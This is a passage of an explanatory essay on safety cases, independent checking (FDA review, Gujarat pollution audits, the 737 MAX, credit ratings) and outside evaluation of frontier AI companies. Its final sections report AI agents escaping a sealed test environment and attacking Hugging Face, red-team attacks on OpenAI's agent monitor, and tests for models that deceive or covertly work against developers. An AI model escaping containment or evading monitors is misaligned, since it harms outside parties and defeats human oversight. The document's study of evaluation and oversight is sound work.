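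So every part of a case can meet a 95% standard of proof while the whole falls short of it. To be sure of 95% overall, the reviewer needs about 98.3% confidence in each of the three sub-claims. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the whole could be as low as 50%, and would be about 60% if they were independent. (The model may still be safe if a sub-claim is false, for instance because nobody finds the hole in the filters. These figures measure how much support the argument provides.)

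The weakest sub-claim limits confidence in the overall argument the most. If the reviewer is 60% sure about the filters and 95% sure of each of the other two sub-claims, the probability that all three hold is about 54%, assuming they are independent. Complete certainty about the other two would raise it only to 60%. The company should therefore pay for better red-teaming before it pays for another security audit.

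Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on evidence, and prefer ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high". That is sensible when the numbers would be guesses, but a reviewer who sees three sub-claims rated "high" can easily rate the whole case "high", forgetting that the doubts about each sub-claim accumulate.

### Back-ups that fail together

A company can also offer several arguments for the same claim, so that the case can still hold if one of them fails. For the filters, it might point to three layers of defence: the model's own trained refusals, a filter that reads each request, and a monitor that reviews conversations and closes suspicious accounts. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a determined attacker. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

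Now suppose that the developers trained all three layers on the same collection of harmful requests. There is a 5% chance that attackers will find a kind of request missing from that collection, which would get past every layer. Each layer still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now just over 5%, about 50 times as high as if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer trained on the same collection could not bring it below 5%.

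Compared with independent doubts, overlapping doubts strengthen a case that needs every sub-claim to be true and weaken one whose arguments are meant to back each other up. Before giving credit for several arguments, a reviewer should check whether they share an assumption. For example, all behavioural tests of an AI model rely on the model behaving in use as it does when tested, and adding more tests does not remove that assumption.

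### From Piper Alpha to Nimrod

Britain's nuclear industry was already using safety cases when, on 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. The judge Lord Cullen led a two-year inquiry that made 106 recommendations, according to SPE's *Process Safety*. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to submit a safety case for every installation, showing that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

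The reviews led to physical changes. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first two years of work under the regulations. By the end of March 1995, the regulator's staff had raised 588 objections that would or might block a case. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

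The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed in March 2005. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

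Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the authors had missed the key dangers. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had helped to write the case, and very few there knew that it existed.

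The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's explanation of why so much effort achieved so little. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In effect, they had assumed the conclusion that the work was meant to test. The assumption also undermined the benefit of having three organisations involved, as with the three layers of defence. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fleet was now older and flying more intensively. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had not raised the alarm.

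Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. But he considered safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry kept safety cases but rejected the risk case. The UK government's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls.

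### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws a harsher lesson from Nimrod. In a statement on offshore drilling, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. She also thinks the task encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In slides from one of her talks, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she says that analysing hazards can reveal problems but can never prove that none remain. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety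 Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias may be impossible to write.

A safety case written this way has the same weakness as a favourable review written by a product's maker. Only the parts that could have come out badly are useful, such as a test the system might have failed.

Defenders have several replies. In a mailing-list thread on Leveson's criticism, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't cripple the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator. His question is less persuasive now, because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a certification that relied heavily on Boeing's own engineers. A post in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same discussion, restates Leveson's claim as a comparison,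 that regulators who rely on safety cases are more likely to accept an unsafe system than regulators who check that companies have taken specific precautions. That version could in principle be tested, because countries and industries differ in which approach they use.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the bias is a natural concern and try to design against it. Authors should search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one, as engineers already do with hazards. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and see how well it stands up. The obvious weakness is that its writers often work for the company seeking approval. Bloomfield and Rushby regard outside reviewers as a good defence, but these usually arrive late and only periodically.

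### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value "poor" and find almost no serious research on whether companies would save more lives by spending the money and effort on other safety work. The main review of the question used published literature and interviews with practitioners, who mostly like safety cases. Reports on large projects amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". Their verdict carries extra weight because all three work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers always write safety cases after finishing a design, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern.

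The offshore regulations come closest to a test. The Health and Safety Executive compared the predicted risk before and after planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained usable figures. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. These figures are predictions by the operators and their contractors, not counts of actual deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Some of the reduction would probably have happened without the regulations, since companies were also responding to the disaster, other new rules and commercial pressures. The regulator estimated that complying with the safety case rules had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

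A better study would be difficult because no company will build the same platform twice, once with a safety case and once without, major accidents are too rare to compare over a few years, and few safety cases are public. Habli and colleagues suggest studying how safety cases change what engineers do, and comparing rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. The offshore record supports one favourable explanation, that an outside reviewer who can refuse a case makes companies find and fix problems. The Nimrod safety case had no reviewer who did this effectively.

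### Safety cases for AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier models grew rapidly in 2024. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a model open to anybody with a free account. The objective was to show that the model had less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They argued that the model lacks the abilities needed for such harm. Their evidence included evaluations, a report by outside red-teamers, and experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous. The case also allowed for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, after which the developer would need a new safety case.

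Buhl and colleagues don't claim that this case would be sound. A risk of 1 in 10 million a year is too low to confirm by observation, which by the rule of three would take about 30 million years without such an event. The case therefore depends on the experts having drawn the danger lines in the right place, which the evaluations can't check. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues argue that showing a company followed its safety framework is not enough, because a safety case must also explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release.

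Also in 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer could rely on the advice of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

Companies and governments quickly took up the idea. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that Anthropic published sketches of three components of a safety case for more dangerous models. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks, and sketched a safety case that relies on controls.

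The argument from inability no longer works for the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic already treat GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 as having some of the dangerous abilities. Developers of such models must argue from safeguards, as in the worked example above, and those arguments have more steps that can fail.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain why the traditional method of building a safety case fits AI poorly. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and analyse its parts, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There is often no agreed right answer against which to score a model, so developers argue that it is no worse than what it replaces, even if nobody ever tested what it replaces. An organisation may also build its product on another company's model, which can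 change without notice and leave the safety case out of date.

Their remedy is a common vocabulary that classifies claims, arguments and evidence by type, and reusable templates for recurring problems, such as what to do when a model changes or when the only comparison is an untested predecessor. This would make it easier to compare cases and notice missing parts. But templates can encourage the mechanical form-filling that Haddon-Cave criticised, and a company can complete a template with weak evidence.

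### What reviewers found missing

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at York, compared AI safety cases with established practice and found that AI developers had adopted the name more than the method. Their main objection is that developers mostly write safety cases for when they release a model, and argue that it is safe because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases that begin before training, cover choices such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

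They also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published template supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with test evidence, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. In the worked example, this would mean concluding that nobody will succeed because twenty teams failed, without mentioning how many people will try.

Their criticism correctly identifies the gap, but AI developers will struggle to fill it. Without a theory like the one aircraft engineers have, evidence of careful development supports a weaker conclusion. Feakins and colleagues offer a sample case covering deceptive models and weapons-related abilities, with separate arguments for development, release and the period afterwards. Its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Like many supposed safety claims, it includes no limit on probability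 and no conditions of use.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases altogether. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's complaint, and Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply works only if companies are willing to record evidence against release as well as for it. Hiding a known problem carries some risk when a regulator can refuse a case, but most AI companies decide for themselves whether their case is good enough.

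## How independent checking works and fails

When a company decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough, the public depends on people who want the answer to be yes. Even if these people are completely honest, their belief that the product is safe is weak evidence. Staff who thought it was dangerous would usually have pushed for changes before its release, so by then nearly everyone responsible for it believes it is safe. Most of them would believe this even if it were unsafe, because they chose the tests, interpreted the odd results and stopped looking when they were satisfied.

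An outside checker can provide stronger evidence only if it is much less likely to pass an unsafe product than a safe one. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 products are unsafe. A strict checker passes 95% of the safe products and 10% of the unsafe ones, while a lax checker passes 99% of the safe products and 90% of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe products passed | Unsafe products passed | Share of passed products that are unsafe | Share of failed products that are unsafe |
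|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 665 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 4% | 89% |
| Lax checker | 693 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 28% | 81% |

Before any check, the probability that a product is unsafe is 30%. A pass from the strict checker lowers it to about 4%, while a pass from the lax checker lowers it only to 28%. This is because the strict checker is 9.5 times as likely to pass a safe product as an unsafe one (0.95/0.10), and the lax checker only 1.1 times as likely (0.99/0.90). The strict checker also raises more false alarms, failing 35 of the 700 safe products compared with 7 for the lax one.

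When a lax checker fails a product, that is still strong evidence of a fault, because someone who passes nearly everything has probably found a problem too obvious to ignore. For the same reason, people should take a company seriously when it admits a fault in its own product.

### Six conditions

Certificates from the two checkers may look identical, and few checkers publish their error rates. Outsiders therefore have to judge how strict a checker is from the circumstances of the work:

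- Who chooses the checker. If the company does, lenient checkers will tend to get the most work.
- Who pays. A checker who hopes to work for the same client next year loses income by failing it now.
- What the checker may see. Someone who receives only the company's summary will struggle to find what the company left out.
- Whether the checker can redo the work from raw data. Without the data, a checker can ask whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, but not whether those results are right.
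- Whether the checker can publish. If the company can suppress bad reports, the public sees only the passes.
- Whether anything follows from a bad finding. If nothing does, the company has little reason to fix the problem.

A checker may meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, an outside evaluator of AI models might have good access but work under a contract that lets the developer redact the report.

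### How the FDA checks a drug company's work

Drug review in the United States comes close to meeting all six conditions. The company can't choose the reviewers, who are government employees, and it can't sell the drug if the agency refuses it. According to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, the review team includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist, who often reanalyse the company's raw data using the methods in the original trial protocol. Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, calls this arguably more rigorous than a journal's peer review. Reviewers can check whether the company chose its hypothesis after seeing the results, which a journal's readers usually can't.

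Access to trial data can change the conclusion about a drug. Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, give the example of the painkiller celecoxib. A prominent article reported, from six-month results, that it caused less major bleeding than rival drugs. The protocol had specified one-year results, and the regulators' analysis of those did not confirm the benefit. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, reports a similar case with the cancer drug olaparib. The FDA found signs, not visible in the published article, that prostate cancer patients without a BRCA mutation might do worse on it, and approved the drug only for patients with the mutation.

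Nobody knows how often a reanalysis would overturn a published result. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review in which 35% of published reanalyses reached a different conclusion from the original study, but researchers are more likely to reanalyse trials they doubt, and journals may prefer reanalyses that find something new. When Burgwinkel and colleagues gave five teams the data from a rectal cancer trial, most of the teams reproduced its main findings.

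The FDA also sends inspectors to the places that produce the data. Its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections, including 609 of clinical investigators (the doctors who run a trial at one site) and 44 of laboratories under Good Laboratory Practice. Of the 609 investigators, 484 needed no action, 110 had problems that the agency left them to correct voluntarily, and 15 were in the worst category, which calls for official action. No laboratory was in that category.

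A failure rate of 2.5% could mean that most investigators do careful work or that the agency is lenient. There is some reason to suspect leniency. The FDA's centres make the final decisions on categories, and inspectors told the GAO that they were frustrated when the drugs centre overrode their recommendations, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the agency publishes the category but few details unless a warning letter follows or the details appear in a drug's review file, according to *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The FDA also can't always get into foreign sites. It now plans to carry out more foreign inspections and be more open about sites that refuse access, and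 it advises companies to consider access when they choose where to run a trial.

Few other checkers have this much access. Rueckbeil (2024), in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*, explains that the European Medicines Agency does not receive patient-level data by default but can request them. The agency has been testing routine use of such data since 2022. Independent researchers have even less access. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that a team tried to re-analyse 62 trials behind European drug approvals and obtained patient data for 10.

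### Who pays the FDA

Companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, company fees covered 77% of the review programme's $1.76 billion cost that year, and the programme took 5,153 staff-years of work. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4,682,003 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

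Charging companies application fees compromises the FDA's independence less than it appears to. A company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the agency decides. The FDA pools the money, and a formula set by Congress determines how much it aims to collect in total, so rejecting one drug barely affects the budget.

But the industry as a whole has leverage over the FDA. Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated terms with the companies, and the current authority expires in September 2027. In the 2026 talks, according to minutes published by the FDA, industry representatives objected that the agency had spent some of the fees on severance pay for staff it had dismissed, and they wanted more control over how it used the money. So although the FDA has little financial reason to favour a particular drug, it has a reason to keep the industry satisfied with the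 speed and style of its reviews.

A bad finding by reviewers doesn't always lead to a refusal either, because one official may have the final say. PharmaVoice reports that Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, twice overruled reviewers to approve Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The reviewers had called the data insufficient and conflicting, and Marks argued that rare diseases require flexibility. A teenage patient died after treatment in 2025, though that death doesn't show that the reviewers were right about the evidence of benefit.

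### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes checkers honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards: auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

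Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the safeguards on third-party pollution audits had not worked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

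Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

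Towards the end, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

| Share of all pollutant readings within the limit | Old system | New system |
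|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. If we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, we can also use the figures to calculate a likelihood ratio for real checkers. Under the old system, auditors passed about 65% of violations, so a pass was only 1.5 times as likely for a compliant reading as for a violation. Under the new system, they passed about 14%, so a pass was about 7 times as likely for a compliant reading.

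Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors. Incentives mattered even for people with the same training and equipment.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed behaviour where a bad finding had consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when a factory exceeded it more than tenfold.

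The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Auditors and the engineers who check them might also start to collude after more than two years. Still, the researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and tentatively put the benefit at $7,300.

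India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 include random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, raises concerns that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation the regulator often relies on checkers inside the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer, under a programme mandated by Congress. Its employees, called authorised representatives, do this work on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Delegation gives the FAA access to far more engineers than it could employ, and American airlines built an excellent safety record under it.

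The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the government's oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

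Some people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators found that in 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the software activated wrongly, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

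The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, so the check had consequences. But Boeing chose and paid the checkers, and as a result the agency never saw some of what Boeing knew. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act as authorised representatives, and penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. The representatives still work for the manufacturer, however. In 2024, an expert panel that Congress had requested reported that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX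 aircraft in 2019 and returned part of that authority in September 2025.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for the ratings. According to Demos, photocopiers then made it easy for investors to get them without paying, while regulators made ratings indispensable to the companies issuing debt. One by one, the agencies began to charge the issuers.

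In the 2000s, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* summarises a Senate inquiry's finding that two rating agencies knew as early as 2006 about high rates of missed payments on risky mortgages, but kept giving investment-grade ratings to securities tied to them for another six months. The inquiry's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that each agency rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 and downgraded a substantial number within a year. By 2010 they had downgraded many top-rated securities to "junk".

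Credit rating agencies could publish their ratings, and a low rating had serious consequences for the issuer. But the issuer chose and paid the agency, and could take its business elsewhere. The ratings also failed because statistical models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that incentives mattered too. In one, an agency's staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than those who dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

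Concern for their reputations did not keep the rating agencies honest before 2008, although defenders of the system had expected it to, especially as only a few firms dominated the market. Reforms after the crisis left the main conflict in place. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, so an agency no longer had to give a good rating to earn its fee. The Senate panel suggested that regulators rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, but Insurance Journal (2011) reported that such reforms might never happen. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning raters to securities, but the commission did not adopt one. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market anywhere in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor.

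### The case against heavy review

Independent checking takes money and time. The FDA received about 119 full applications in the 2025 fiscal year, counting those exempt from fees. Its review programme, which also covers work such as reviewing trial plans and changes to approved drugs, cost about $15 million per application, between a tenth and a half of the cost of a pivotal trial at the prices Prasad and Makary gave. Review also delays safe products. Company fees have shortened those delays by paying for more reviewers, but a regulator also has to keep its reviewers. The FDA's drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, according to BioSpace's *2025 Reshaped the FDA. What Will 2026 Hold?*.

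Skilled checkers are scarce, and redoing someone else's work takes time they could spend on new research. Burgwinkel and colleagues quote two scientists from a British trial of badger culling, who called routine replication of analyses before publication "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise". A later reanalysis of that trial's data reached substantially different results. In a trial of a programme to help patients manage lung disease, a coding error swapped the two groups, so a harmful programme looked beneficial. The researchers found the error only because they reanalysed the data after publication.

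Random checks are one way to use scarce experts efficiently. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and engineers recheck each report with a probability of 20%, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of the false ones. Random checks work well when the same people produce many similar reports, but they are much less useful for a new type of aircraft, where there is only one design to check and a single missed fault can kill hundreds of people.

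Close contact can also make regulators too sympathetic to the companies they review, a problem known as regulatory capture. After two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab gave conflicting results, the FDA and Biogen, the drug's manufacturer, set up a "collaborative workstream" to work out which data to rely on. Records released by House Oversight Committee Democrats describe an "aligned mission" to move the work forward. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, although its own statistical reviewer had objected and its outside advisers had rejected the evidence. Some cooperation is necessary because the company knows its data best, but a reviewer who helps build the case for a drug is poorly placed to judge it.

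Finally, checks can become a formality. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely used them. Industry went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports, but lost. An audit like this still costs money, and it does harm if anyone believes it. In the earlier example, 28% of the products that the lax checker passes are unsafe. A buyer who mistakes that checker for the strict one will think the figure is 4%, and may skip precautions they would have taken with an unchecked product.

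## Outside evaluation of AI companies

AI companies do not need approval from an American or European regulator before they release a frontier model. Instead, they invite outside evaluators, some of whom have worked in the companies' offices since October 2026 with access to unreleased models. Because the companies decide whom to invite and what to show them, the value of a favourable report as evidence of safety depends heavily on the terms of the invitation.

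### The evaluators

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its website lists 27 technical staff. Most of its money comes from donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, but the companies give it extensive free access to their models.

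The other evaluators vary in how they earn their money:

- Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.
- Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how models behave.
- Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down.
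- SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological threats.
- Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

Britain and the United States have government bodies that test AI models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Congress gave its predecessor about $10 million for 2024. Neither had the legal power to demand access to models when it began. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the American centre was about to get a new director.

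These are small sums by the standards of drug regulation. METR announced in its *Updates* in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The FDA's drug review programme costs about 25 times as much in a single year. If reviewing a model cost as much as reviewing a drug application, METR's new money would pay for fewer than five reviews. A company that released a model every ten weeks, the interval between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, would need about five a year. Barnes says METR struggles to hire enough researchers even with the money it has, so more donations may not help quickly.

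### Access before September 2026

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the tests it arranged for GPT-5, which covered the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. But when METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it noted that OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

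METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. Between 16 February and 16 March, it studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own organisations. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without this statement, outside readers could not tell whether a gap in the report hid a customer's name or the most alarming result.

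An exercise at OpenAI that summer had weaker terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

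Also in July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sealed-off test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Their researchers first planned two days on site but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

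The investigators praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they would have missed those transcripts if they had not noticed the gaps, and outsiders can't count on noticing such gaps. Mie and Rudén found the missing pesticide studies by comparing two regulators' files, but an outside evaluator of an AI company usually has no second file to compare.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised employee-like access too.

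Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It wants evaluators with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. CNA describes the three tiers of access in detail.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
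| Middle | More information | Anything, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public | None named |
| Top | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

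SecureBio's terms are much tighter. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says this arrangement helps build a working relationship with new evaluators, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. Under the current terms, a favourable report from SecureBio would be weaker evidence for outsiders than one from METR, even if SecureBio's scientists were just as strict, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic was still negotiating terms with Faculty when it named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September.

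### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement has its own subject and limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
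| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) | The work covers one training run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they miss | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
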